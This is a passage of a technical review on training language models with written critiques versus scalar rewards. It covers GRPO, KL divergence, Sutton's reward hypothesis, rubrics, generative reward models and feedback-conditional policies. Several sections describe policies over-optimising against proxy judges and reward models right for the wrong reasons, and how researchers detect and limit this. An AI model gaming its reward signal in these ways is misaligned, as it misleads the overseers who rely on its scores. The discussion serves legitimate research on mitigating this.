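# Language Feedback and Scalar Reward in Training Language Models

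## How a written judgement becomes a change in a model

People and programs correct language models mostly in words. A user complains that an answer is too long, a compiler prints an error message, or a second model describes a gap in a proof. Most reinforcement learning on language models turns each judgement into a scalar reward, a single number that scores a whole response, instead of using the words directly. It then changes the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

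Researchers now disagree about whether training needs to convert a written judgement into a number. Some defend the conversion. Others train the model on the critique itself (the written account of what is right or wrong in one response), use the critique to correct single words of the response, or leave the model unchanged and store the lesson as text. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, call all of these methods verbal reinforcement learning, including those that end in a number. Such a broad label makes the disagreement harder to see, so it helps to follow a sentence of feedback from when someone writes it to when the model changes.

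### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and the text written so far. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.36. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and a complete response sampled during training is called a rollout.

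Training changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine these probabilities. For any token in a text, calculus gives the direction in which to move the weights to make that token a little more likely. Training methods differ in which tokens they make more or less likely, and by how much. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, someone supplies a good response and the training program makes every token in it more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own rollouts instead, and the training program makes them more or less likely according to their scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) similarly describes fine-tuning as working token by token towards one specific text, while reinforcement learning from human feedback works on whole responses and can also move the model away from bad ones.

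The scores come mainly from verifiers and reward models. A verifier is a program that runs tests or compares final answers, and it usually returns 1 or 0. A reward model is a language model that has been either trained on people's choices between pairs of responses or prompted to act as a judge, and it outputs a score. Some reward models, called generative, write a critique before they score. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that training typically keeps only the score and throws the critique away, even though it has already been generated.

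### One update in numbers

Suppose the prompt is to write a Python function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the original order. The model produces four rollouts. The first works. The other three convert the list to a set, which removes the duplicates but loses the order. The verifier returns 1, 0, 0, 0.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for this kind of training, compares each rollout with the others in its group. The mean reward here is 0.25. Subtracting it from each reward gives the advantage, a measure of how much better a rollout did than the policy's average:

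| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the order | 1 | 0.75 |
| Loses the order | 0 | −0.25 |
| Loses the order | 0 | −0.25 |
| Loses the order | 0 | −0.25 |

Every token of a rollout then gets that rollout's advantage. The update pushes up the probability of the working function's tokens with weight 0.75 and pushes down the probability of each failed function's tokens with weight 0.25. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that when rewards are 1 or 0, the update equals k(G − k)/G² times (the average push towards the correct rollouts minus the average push towards the incorrect ones), where G is the number of rollouts and k is the number of correct ones. The multiplier k(G − k)/G² is 3/16 in the example and is largest when half the rollouts succeed.

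Giving every token in a rollout the same value is less crude than it sounds. If all four rollouts open with the same line, the successful one pushes that line by 0.75 and the three failed ones by −0.25 each. These pushes cancel, so learning starts where the rollouts differ. After that point, a failed rollout may contain nine sound lines and one faulty call, and all ten get −0.25. The penalty concentrates on the faulty call only over many groups, as the sound lines appear in successful rollouts as well as failed ones.

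The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would turn 0.75 and −0.25 into about 1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed that division because it gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. The paper also removed a division by response length that reduced the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. The example here leaves out both divisions.

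If all four rollouts lose the order, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. Four successes would have the same result. According to Bay and Yearick, a model that solves a problem with probability p produces a group of G attempts with identical rewards with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a problem that it solves one time in twenty, this happens in about two-thirds of groups of eight. They applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards. That figure is specific to those problems and to right-or-wrong marking, and a judge that gave graded marks would produce fewer exact ties. An all-zero group may still contain useful information, such as an error message and line number from each failed attempt at a programming problem, but the update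 is zero and doesn't use it.

### Comparing whole distributions

A score is one way to decide how hard to push. Another is to compare the model's probabilities with those of a second model, the teacher, and train the first model, the student, to match them. This is distillation, and it needs a measure of how far apart two distributions lie. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

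The KL divergence between P and Q is zero when they are identical, and its value depends on which comes first. Suppose the next token in a program could be "for" or "while". The teacher gives each a probability of 0.5, and the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 1.61 with the teacher first (the forward KL) and 0.64 with the student first (the reverse KL). The forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the student's low probability for "while" adds a lot to the divergence. The reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so the mismatch on "while" has little effect.

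*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes the consequences in the standard terms. Forward KL is mode-covering, so it pushes the student to spread its probability over all the outputs to which the teacher gives high probability. Reverse KL is mode-seeking and lets the student settle on one of those outputs and drop the rest. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) proves that the two orders become equivalent as the teacher's distribution becomes flat, so that reverse KL no longer narrows the student. In the paper's experiments on large language models, however, reverse KL did not broaden the student on average.

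Each order of the KL divergence tends to be used with a different source of text. In Lambert's account, the older kind of distillation uses forward KL on text that the teacher wrote, so the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation uses reverse KL on the student's own rollouts. In a common implementation, each sampled token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student in the example writes "for", that token gets log 0.5 − log 0.99, or about −0.68, while the next token may get a positive value. GRPO would give both tokens the same advantage. The teacher need not be a larger model. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use one model as both student and teacher, and add the feedback to the teacher's prompt.

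Ordinary reinforcement learning also uses KL divergence, as a penalty. Training usually starts from a model that is already good at many things, and optimizing for a reward can make it worse at them. So the objective is often the expected reward minus β × KL(policy ‖ reference), where the reference is the model before this training began and a larger β keeps the policy closer to it.

### What a single score leaves out

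Luo and colleagues use two critiques to show what is lost when a critique is reduced to a score. One calls a response "redundant but correct", and the other calls a response compact but full of typos. A judge could reasonably turn either critique into a reward of 0.8, even though the first response needs cutting and the second needs proofreading.

When a critique is reduced to a score, the update can reinforce the flaw the critique identified. Suppose two responses each score 0.8, one with redundant sentences and the other with typos. If their group's mean is 0.6, every token in both responses gets an advantage of 0.2, so training makes the redundant sentences and the typos more likely. Other responses in the group can partly correct this. If one is both compact and clean and scores 1.0, its advantage is twice as large, and over many prompts the model shifts towards responses like it. But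 the model has to produce such a response before training can reward it, whereas a person who had read either critique could have written one straight away.

The example is an illustration, not a measurement. A more careful judge might score the two responses differently, or use a rubric (a written list of criteria) to give separate marks for correctness, brevity and spelling, but adding those marks together would lose the distinction. Luo and colleagues raise two further objections. First, some feedback has no obvious numerical score, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" Second, scores from different tasks do not share a scale, since it is easier to get praise for an easy sum than for a hard program. GRPO partly addresses the problem of scale by comparing a response only with other responses to the same prompt, but it does not help with feedback that nobody knows how to score.

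### Where the words can go

Suppose a reviewer writes of one of the failed functions, "It removes the duplicates but doesn't keep the original order." There are three ways to use that comment to change the model.

A written judgement can become a score. If the judgement is a review of a function, the reviewer or a model reading the review might give the function 0, or 0.4 for a partial success, and only that number enters the update. Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods along a spectrum from those that keep the full critique to those that keep one scalar. Methods that score each step of a solution fall in between, losing the reasons but keeping the location of the fault. Tayal and colleagues put preference training at the scalar end, since it records only which of two responses was better.

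Training can also use the critique as text. In the simplest version, the critique is used to produce a corrected function, and the model is fine-tuned on the correction. Tayal and colleagues report that early work then dropped the critique and kept only the improved response, while later work left the critique in the prompt as a condition on the output. Luo and colleagues propose a feedback-conditional policy, which learns to produce the kind of response that would receive a given piece of feedback. A user can then ask for the kind that would receive praise. Self-distillation also uses the critique as text. The critique is added to the teacher's prompt, which changes the probabilities that the student has to match. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained to act on critiques may also act on mistaken ones.

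A written judgement can also be saved as a note, such as "when removing duplicates, keep the original order." Someone, or the model itself, puts the note in a prompt or a memory file that the model reads before its next task. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the improvement is lost if the note is deleted, whereas a change in the weights carries over to every later conversation. Tayal and colleagues treat this difference in persistence as the main division in the field.

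The same feedback can be used in more than one way. For example, a coding agent can read the error messages from its failed tests and revise its patch, and its developers can later use the successful and failed attempts as preference data to train the model.

### Three claims that need separating

People arguing about scalar rewards tend to conflate three claims. One is plainly true, one is false as a general rule, and one is philosophical.

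Nobody in this debate denies that the learning algorithm needs numbers. Even when a model trains only on prose, the software turns the tokens into integers, computes their log-probabilities, adds these into a loss and follows the gradient. So a method can be "reward-free" even if its code uses numbers.

In GRPO, as worked through above, the judge's assessment of each response must reach the learner as a single number. This is not true of supervised fine-tuning on a corrected response, where nobody needs to grade the original attempt, or of on-policy distillation, where every token has its own value. Only experiments can settle whether such methods do as well as those that score responses. The distinction is also not always clear, because a method that trains on text but first discards the bad examples has scored each example 1 or 0.

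Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be expressed as one number. It concerns what an agent is ultimately trying to achieve and leaves open how to teach the agent. A call centre might judge itself entirely by the share of callers who leave satisfied and still train its staff by talking to them. An engineer can use pass-or-fail tests because they are easy to run, without having a view on whether every human purpose can be expressed as one number.

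Luo and colleagues open their paper with Sutton's hypothesis and then describe scalar rewards as something reinforcement learning algorithms once needed in order to run. The hypothesis is a claim about goals, but their experiments bear only on the engineering question of whether training needs scalar rewards. If a model learns well from critiques, it did not need a score for each response, but that is not evidence for or against Sutton's hypothesis. Hübotter and colleagues criticize only the scalar outcome reward, which they call an information bottleneck, and keep the rest of reinforcement learning.

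## The case for ending in a single number

People who defend scalar rewards can accept that a critique contains more information than a score. Their best argument is that a judge can use language to decide the score, by comparing a response with written criteria and explaining its faults before giving the number that is used to train the model. Better criteria and explanations would then produce better scores without changing the learning algorithm. This argument depends on whether a number can express what people want from a model, and on whether training with numbers works well in practice.

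### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's 2004 hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal over time. "Expected" means averaged over chance, so a policy that earns 10 half the time and 0 otherwise is worth 5, the same as a policy that always earns 5.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton extended Sutton's hypothesis from goals to abilities. They argued that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence, including perception, language and social skills, because an agent would acquire these abilities if it needed them to get its reward. If they are right, a language model rewarded for correct proofs would learn to plan them without anyone explaining how.

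Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a reward for each step can represent these preferences if and only if five conditions hold:

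- Completeness: for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B still prefers A when both options become gambles with the same chance of ending in C instead.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
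- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that a number can represent the value of a whole history. With the fifth, that number can be built from separate rewards, one per step, so the value of a history that begins with step t is r(t) + γ(t) × (the value of the rest). Without the fifth condition, a reward still exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues treat this as a serious drawback because an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. It matters less for language models because a judge usually reads the whole response before scoring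 it, so the first four conditions are enough.

### Goals that no reward can express

Suppose a style guide allows either British or American spelling but forbids mixing them, and a reward adds up a separate score for each word. A text with "colour" and "centre" follows the guide, and so does one with "color" and "center". Together, the two mixed texts, "colour" with "center" and "color" with "centre", contain the same four words as the two consistent texts, so both pairs have the same total reward. The reward therefore cannot rank both mixed texts below both consistent ones.

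Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current state and action, can express tasks of this sort. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one, and the state records only the agent's position. They also generated random tasks in small environments, 200 for each setting they tried, and nearly every setting included some tasks that no Markov reward could express.

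Bowling and colleagues show that tasks in which one choice depends on another violate their fifth condition. They cite later work by Abel and colleagues that solves the problem by adding information to the state as a form of memory. A judge who reads the whole text, for example, can give 1 for consistent spelling and 0 for mixed spelling. Abel and colleagues also suggest that a reward may fail to convey a task described in natural language, because rewards and language work at different levels of abstraction, but their theorems do not cover that case.

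Another objection concerns conflicting aims. Silver and colleagues had said that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted sums rule out some reasonable compromises. Suppose one response gets 10 for accuracy and 0 for politeness, another gets 0 and 10, and a third gets 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, the third response always scores 4, while at least one of the others scores 5 or more. No weighting selects the third response, although someone who judges a response by its lowest mark would choose it. Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent with separate rewards can adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas one that has seen only the total has no basis for doing so.

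The judge can score each response by the lower of its two marks, which gives 0, 0 and 4, since the score doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The difficulty returns when a goal concerns the model's average behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that when a goal ranks policies by their average marks on several objectives, a single reward can replace the separate marks only if it is a weighted sum of them. Suppose a policy alternates between the accurate but rude response and the polite but inaccurate one. It averages 5 on both objectives, while a policy that always gives one of those responses averages 0 on one objective. The alternating policy is therefore better when policies are ranked by their lowest average. But any reward for individual responses gives the alternating policy the average of the two responses' rewards, so it cannot rank that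 policy above both of the others. A developer who wants to do as well as possible for the worst-served group of users has a goal of this kind.

Skalse and Abate concede that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, there is a reward that makes that policy the best one. But they require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy and the reward has to distinguish between the imperfect ones it does find. This requirement is fair for language models, since nobody trains them to a perfect score.

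Bowling and colleagues respond to such examples by identifying the condition each one breaks. Quotas, for instance, break independence. Suppose a support assistant should be as helpful as possible while giving long answers at most 10% of the time. A policy that always writes long answers breaks the quota, so a policy of moderately helpful short answers is better. But if each policy is used for only a tenth of requests, and the rest get brief, barely helpful answers, both mixtures meet the quota. The mixture with long answers is more helpful, so the preference reverses. By Bowling and colleagues' definition, a person with this quota does not have a goal. But people commonly want quotas, and excluding them from the definition does not make them easier to express as a reward.

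The completeness condition also excludes some people's values. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must reject the idea that some goods are incomparable. Someone can be unable to rank justice against mercy without being indifferent between them, and a reward cannot represent that distinction.

So Sutton's hypothesis holds for a large and well-defined class of goals but not for everything people want. The exceptions are a limited problem for scoring whole responses, because a judge can take account of anything visible in the response, including its consistency and its worst marks. But a score for one response cannot express a preference about the pattern across many responses, such as variety or a quota. A critique of one response has much the same limitation.

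### Why numbers are useful in training

A model's probabilities over all possible responses add up to 1, so making one response more likely makes others less likely. Training therefore trades responses off against each other, even if nobody has decided how it should. A score makes the trade-off explicit because it ranks any two responses. If one response is criticized as "repetitive" and another as "full of typos", the critiques alone don't establish which is better, and somebody has to decide that before an algorithm such as GRPO can compare the responses.

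Numbers are also easy to average, which reduces noise. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) found that when Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same story several times, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Averaging nine independent grades would reduce a standard deviation of 4.5 to 1.5. Nine critiques can't be combined in a comparable way, because someone has to decide which remarks to keep. Averaging does not remove a bias the judges share, and it can hide real disagreement between them.

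The biggest advantage of a single number is scale. A critique concerns one response, and after a few updates the policy writes different ones. A scoring model can immediately mark as many of those new responses as training requires. On Ye and Benton's two tasks, training directly on an expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 graded samples. At ten minutes a sample, a person would need more than 16,000 hours to write that many assessments. But the policy may learn to produce responses that the scoring model overrates.

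### Rubrics

A rubric divides one broad judgement into several narrow ones. Suppose a rubric for a factual question gives 4 points for a correct answer, 3 for avoiding repetition and 3 for correct spelling, and the score is the total divided by 10. A group of four rollouts might look like this:

| Response | Correct (4) | No repetition (3) | Correct spelling (3) | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
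| Repetitive | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| Misspelt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| Faultless | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.15 |

The repetitive and misspelt responses have the same score, but the update still goes in the right direction. The repeated sentences appear only in the repetitive response and the spelling mistakes only in the misspelt one, so training makes both faults less likely. The correct answer appears in three responses whose advantages add up to 0.15, so training makes it more likely.

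This result depends on the faultless response. If a second wrong answer replaced it, the mean would be 0.65 and the repetitive and misspelt responses would each have an advantage of 0.05, so training would reinforce their faults.

The weights also need care, because in the table a wrong answer scores only 0.1 less than a correct one with a flaw. A designer can avoid this by giving 0 to every wrong answer and using the other criteria only to separate the correct ones. A single number can represent a strict order of priorities when the top priority is pass-or-fail and the scores for the rest have a maximum, though Vamplew and colleagues are right that it can't do so in general.

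Rubrics are most useful where no program can check the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed using them to extend reinforcement learning beyond checkable tasks, and work published in 2026 trains models to write the rubrics. According to *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Rubric-ARM alternates between training a rubric writer and training a judge, and rewards the rubric writer only when the judge picks the response that people preferred. Li and colleagues object that no human critique guides the rubrics. A rubric that leads to the right choice for a bad reason earns the same reward as a sound one.

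### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

The same weakness affects generative reward models. In the common version, the model reads two responses, criticises both and names the better one. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human preference and 0 otherwise. With two possible verdicts, a random guess is right half the time. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a correct guess also reinforces the critique that came before it.

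Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, give the example of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. A reward model described both as factually correct and chose the one with the better structure. A human annotator chose the same answer because the other contained historical errors. Training on verdicts alone would give the reward model full reward and make it more likely to overlook errors.

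Wang and colleagues measured how common this is using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences between pairs of responses. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each model's critique with the human one. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning, because there are too many possible answers to guess the right one easily. The figures for critiques are probably too high, because a critique counted as flawed if it overlapped too little with the human one, even if it identified a real fault that the annotator had left out.

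Gemini 2.5 Pro judged critiques much more accurately when it had a human critique for comparison. On 49 critiques that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand, it agreed with 73% of the labels when it judged a critique directly, and with 92% when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human one.

Their method, RM-NLHF, adds this comparison to the reward. A wrong verdict earns 0 and a correct verdict earns 1, plus a bonus if the critique shares enough of the human's main points. Few datasets include human critiques, so a second reward model learns to predict the bonus from examples that have them and supplies it for the rest. Wang and colleagues keep updating this second model during training because its predictions become less accurate as the critiques change. When they gave the bonus only to examples with human critiques, the results were worse than with no bonus.

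The gain in accuracy is smaller than Wang and colleagues report. They give their 7-billion-parameter model an average of 0.648 on seven benchmarks, but the seven scores they list average 0.634. An otherwise identical model without the bonus averaged 0.616, so the improvement is 1.9 percentage points, not 3.2. The benefit was clearer when they used the reward models to choose the best of eight attempts at programming problems. The underlying model solved 77% of the HumanEval+ problems on its own. Using the reward model trained only on verdicts to choose lowered this to 75%, while using RM-NLHF raised it to 86%.

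Li and colleagues argue that reducing a human critique to a bonus still wastes most of it. In EnGRICH, one model learns from human critiques to write a rubric of the key points that a good critique of a given pair should contain. A second model checks the reward model's critique against the rubric and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the quality of the critique is

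$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or about 0.67. An incorrect point counts twice as much against the score as a missing one. As in RM-NLHF, this quality score adds to the reward only when the verdict is correct.

EnGRICH also uses the marks as text. When every verdict in a group is wrong, GRPO has no training signal, so the system shows the reward model one of its failed critiques with the rubric and the marks, but without the correct verdict, and asks it to try again. If the new verdict is correct, the new attempt replaces the failed one and the group provides a training signal.

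Li and colleagues trained two base models on 60,000 pairs of responses, of which 12,000 had human critiques. The average scores on seven benchmarks were:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

RM-NLHF does no better here than training on verdicts alone, so its advantage may be smaller than reported. However, researchers often get worse results from a rival's method than its inventors do, and Wang and colleagues had trained on 164,000 pairs.

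With Gemma3-12B, removing the quality score from EnGRICH lowers the model's average by 2.2 points and raises the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%. Removing the second attempts, the part that uses feedback as text, lowers the average by only 1.0. The average falls most, by 3.6 points, when the rubric writer is no longer updated after learning from the human critiques, which leaves the model slightly below the one trained on verdicts alone. The human critiques were a useful starting point, but the rubric writer also had to learn from tens of thousands of plain preferences. The improvement carried over to policies. When Li and colleagues trained a small model for 100 steps with each reward model, its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, rose from 84.8 to 87.1 with EnGRICH and fell to 83.7 with the reward model trained on verdicts alone.

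A reward model can also learn from language without writing critiques. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained one to rewrite a rejected response as the preferred one. They then compared the policy's response with the rewrite and gave each token a score of 1, 0 or −1. In one version of the experiment, they added up these scores to give the policy the usual single number per response. On summaries of dialogues, a 2-billion-parameter policy trained with this single number beat its starting point 80% of the time according to GPT-4, compared with 61% for a conventional reward model. Training with the separate token scores raised this to 83%, so the single number kept nearly all the benefit. On safety, the gap was larger, with a win rate of 71% for the single number and 88% for the separate scores, and only the separate scores kept the model from becoming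 much less helpful.

### Teaching a judge with expert comments

Ye and Benton tested how much a small number of expert comments could contribute to training on two tasks that no program can grade. The open model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment research project. Stronger models stood in for human experts, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. They wrote a detailed assessment and gave a score for each response they graded. A proxy judge, built from the same model as the policy, learned from these assessments and scored responses during reinforcement learning.

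The results are percentages of the gap between two scores. The higher score, counted as 100%, is what the policy reached when Ye and Benton trained it directly on the expert's scores, stopping when its outputs began to lose their variety. This training raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The lower score appears to be the policy's score before training, so recovering 35% of the gap on stories means an improvement of about 14 points. They also trained the policy with an untaught proxy, which had the expert's grading instructions but none of its assessments, and used the version of the policy from just before the expert's scores began to fall. That version recovered 8% of the gap on stories and 39% on plans.

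In the first method, the proxy learns from its prompt. For stories, the most successful version used a general rubric and worked as follows:

1. The expert assesses some of the policy's current responses.
2. A model turns ten assessments into a rubric for the proxy. It does this 20 times, and the three rubrics that agree best with the expert on 800 graded responses are used together.
3. The policy trains for 50 steps on the proxy's scores, each of which is an average over several gradings.
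4. The expert grades 100 new responses. If its scores have dropped by a standard deviation or more, training stops and the process returns to the first step. Otherwise the policy trains for another 50 steps.

The check in the fourth step detects over-optimisation, where the proxy's scores keep rising while the expert's fall. Ye and Benton stop there because they found the damage hard to reverse. The method recovered up to 35% of the gap on stories with about 3,000 expert samples, 50 times fewer than direct training used. It used most of those samples to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation, and rubrics written after the first update brought little further improvement.

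The second method fine-tunes the proxy on the expert's full assessments. Ye and Benton found these proxies more robust, so they updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for over-optimisation.

| Task | How the proxy learned | Gap recovered | Expert samples compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | From its prompt | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, less data | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
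| Stories | Fine-tuning, more data | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Research plans | From its prompt | Up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Research plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times fewer |

On research plans, the prompt method did no better than the untaught proxy's 39%, so the expert's comments helped there only when they were used to update the proxy's weights. Using the comments to improve the policy's own prompt, without any training, recovered 25% on plans and nothing on stories.

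The best evidence that language and scalar rewards can work together comes from two comparisons on the story task, which separate the effect of the comments from the effect of the scores. Ye and Benton trained one proxy to predict the expert's score without seeing the comments. It had as much data as the proxy that recovered the whole gap, yet the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update. Another proxy, trained using the comments but not the scores, recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as one trained using both. The comments contained the information the proxy needed to score stories well, and the policy still learned only from numbers.

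Ye and Benton also explain why an imperfect judge can help at all. If each update changes a response's probability in proportion to the proxy's advantage, the expert's expected score changes by approximately

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{expert}} \times A_{\text{proxy}}\right]$$

where η is the size of the update, R is the expert's score and A is the proxy's advantage. A proxy that agrees with the expert more often than chance should therefore improve the policy at first. But agreement declines as the policy changes, and it declined fastest for the proxies that were easiest to over-optimise. The formula is only a rough guide, since in some later rounds the expert's scores fell while the correlation was still positive.

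The study covers two tasks with one or two runs per method, and Claude Opus both wrote the comments and judged success. It therefore measures how efficiently a policy can learn to produce outputs that Claude Opus judges successful. Claude Opus can write as many long comments as the experiment needs, whereas human experts may write shorter and less consistent ones. Ye and Benton also did not try training the policy's weights directly on the comments, so their results show that comments improve a judge but not that the policy needs a judge.

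## Training on the critique itself, with no reward

Ye and Benton used an expert's comments to improve a judge, but the policy still learned from the judge's scores. A more radical proposal is to drop the scores and train the policy on the comments. Luo and colleagues argue that a language model doesn't need scores because it can already interpret a comment such as "redundant but correct". In their view, reinforcement learning works because the model tries things and its environment responds, and that response need not be a number.

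Models show some understanding of feedback. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that when a user reports an error in generated code, the model can often work out which part was wrong and suggest a fix. Training on critiques is meant to keep that benefit after the comment is removed from the prompt, which researchers call internalisation.

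### Imitating corrected responses

The earliest methods fine-tuned the policy on corrected responses and left the comment out of its prompt. Scheurer and colleagues (2023) did this in imitation learning from language feedback. Chen and colleagues (2024) used a refinement model to make the corrections.

Constitutional AI (2022) replaced the human reviewer with the model itself. In its critique-and-revision stage, the model criticises its own response against written principles and then rewrites it. The rewritten responses become training data. Tayal and colleagues warn that when one model both writes and judges, training can amplify that model's biases.

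Imitating corrections has a clear advantage over GRPO when every attempt at a problem fails, since a single comment may be enough to produce a working answer to imitate. But the correction has to be better than the original. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version of the method, which trains on a revision only if it improves on the first attempt, so somebody still has to compare the two. Luo and colleagues object that such methods assume detailed and reliable feedback. A user who writes "I am confused" has given a real judgement, but the model cannot do much with it.

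### Putting the feedback before the response

Another approach keeps the original response, good or bad, and trains the model to produce it when the prompt contains the feedback that response received. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) call their version ALT in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*. The model learns which kinds of response go with which kinds of feedback, and the user then puts praise in the prompt to get the kind of response that goes with it. ALT does not train the model to correct responses, although Tayal and colleagues describe it as learning to turn critiques into corrections.

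In their first experiment, Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue text without becoming toxic. A scoring program rated each continuation for toxicity, and they sorted the ratings into five bands, labelled from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". They then trained the model to produce each continuation when given its label in the prompt. From the second round on, they sampled new continuations with the label "nontoxic" in the prompt, labelled them by their actual toxicity, and trained again.

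The labels contain no more information than the scores they came from, so ALT tests only whether expressing a score in ordinary words helps, which is narrower than testing the value of a critique. Quark, an earlier method, uses the same five bands but marks each with a new token that has no meaning before training. When each model wrote 25 continuations of a prompt, the most toxic one scored 0.527 on average for the original GPT-2, 0.148 for Quark and 0.082 for ALT. Ordinary words seem to help because the model has already learned that "toxic" and "nontoxic" are opposites and that "slightly toxic" lies between them.

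Abadal Lloret and colleagues also report that ALT is 62% less toxic than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, but this figure is probably too high. The PPO score of 0.218 came from an older version of the scoring program. When they rescored Quark with the newer version, its toxicity fell from 0.196 to 0.148. If PPO's score fell by the same proportion, ALT's advantage would be about 50%.

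GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries of Reddit posts to PPO's 50% of the time, and Quark's to PPO's only 36% of the time. ALT used 19,000 training prompts and PPO used 116,000. However, ALT generated 96 summaries for each prompt to find examples for every label, so it didn't necessarily need fewer summaries. In a third experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged replies in a dialogue, and labels such as "Harmless and very helpful" worked better than a string of numbers with the same meaning.

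In the closest test of training on real critiques, Abadal Lloret and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to comment freely on each summary instead of choosing a label. After six rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original 51% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo had sometimes given contradictory comments on the same summary, and the researchers suspect that this inconsistency left the model with nothing reliable to learn.

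### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy (FCP) applies the same idea to free-form feedback, with a more capable model and judge. The offline stage has three steps:

1. A reference model, which is the model before this training, writes responses to a set of prompts.
2. A person or another model comments on each response.
3. The policy trains on each response with its comment placed before the prompt, between two markers. Training makes every token of the response more likely in that context, as in supervised fine-tuning.

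The third step trains the model on good and bad responses in the same way. The model learns to write a muddled proof after the critique "incoherent and incomplete" and a clear proof after "accurate and clear". Users then put praise before the prompt to get a good response.

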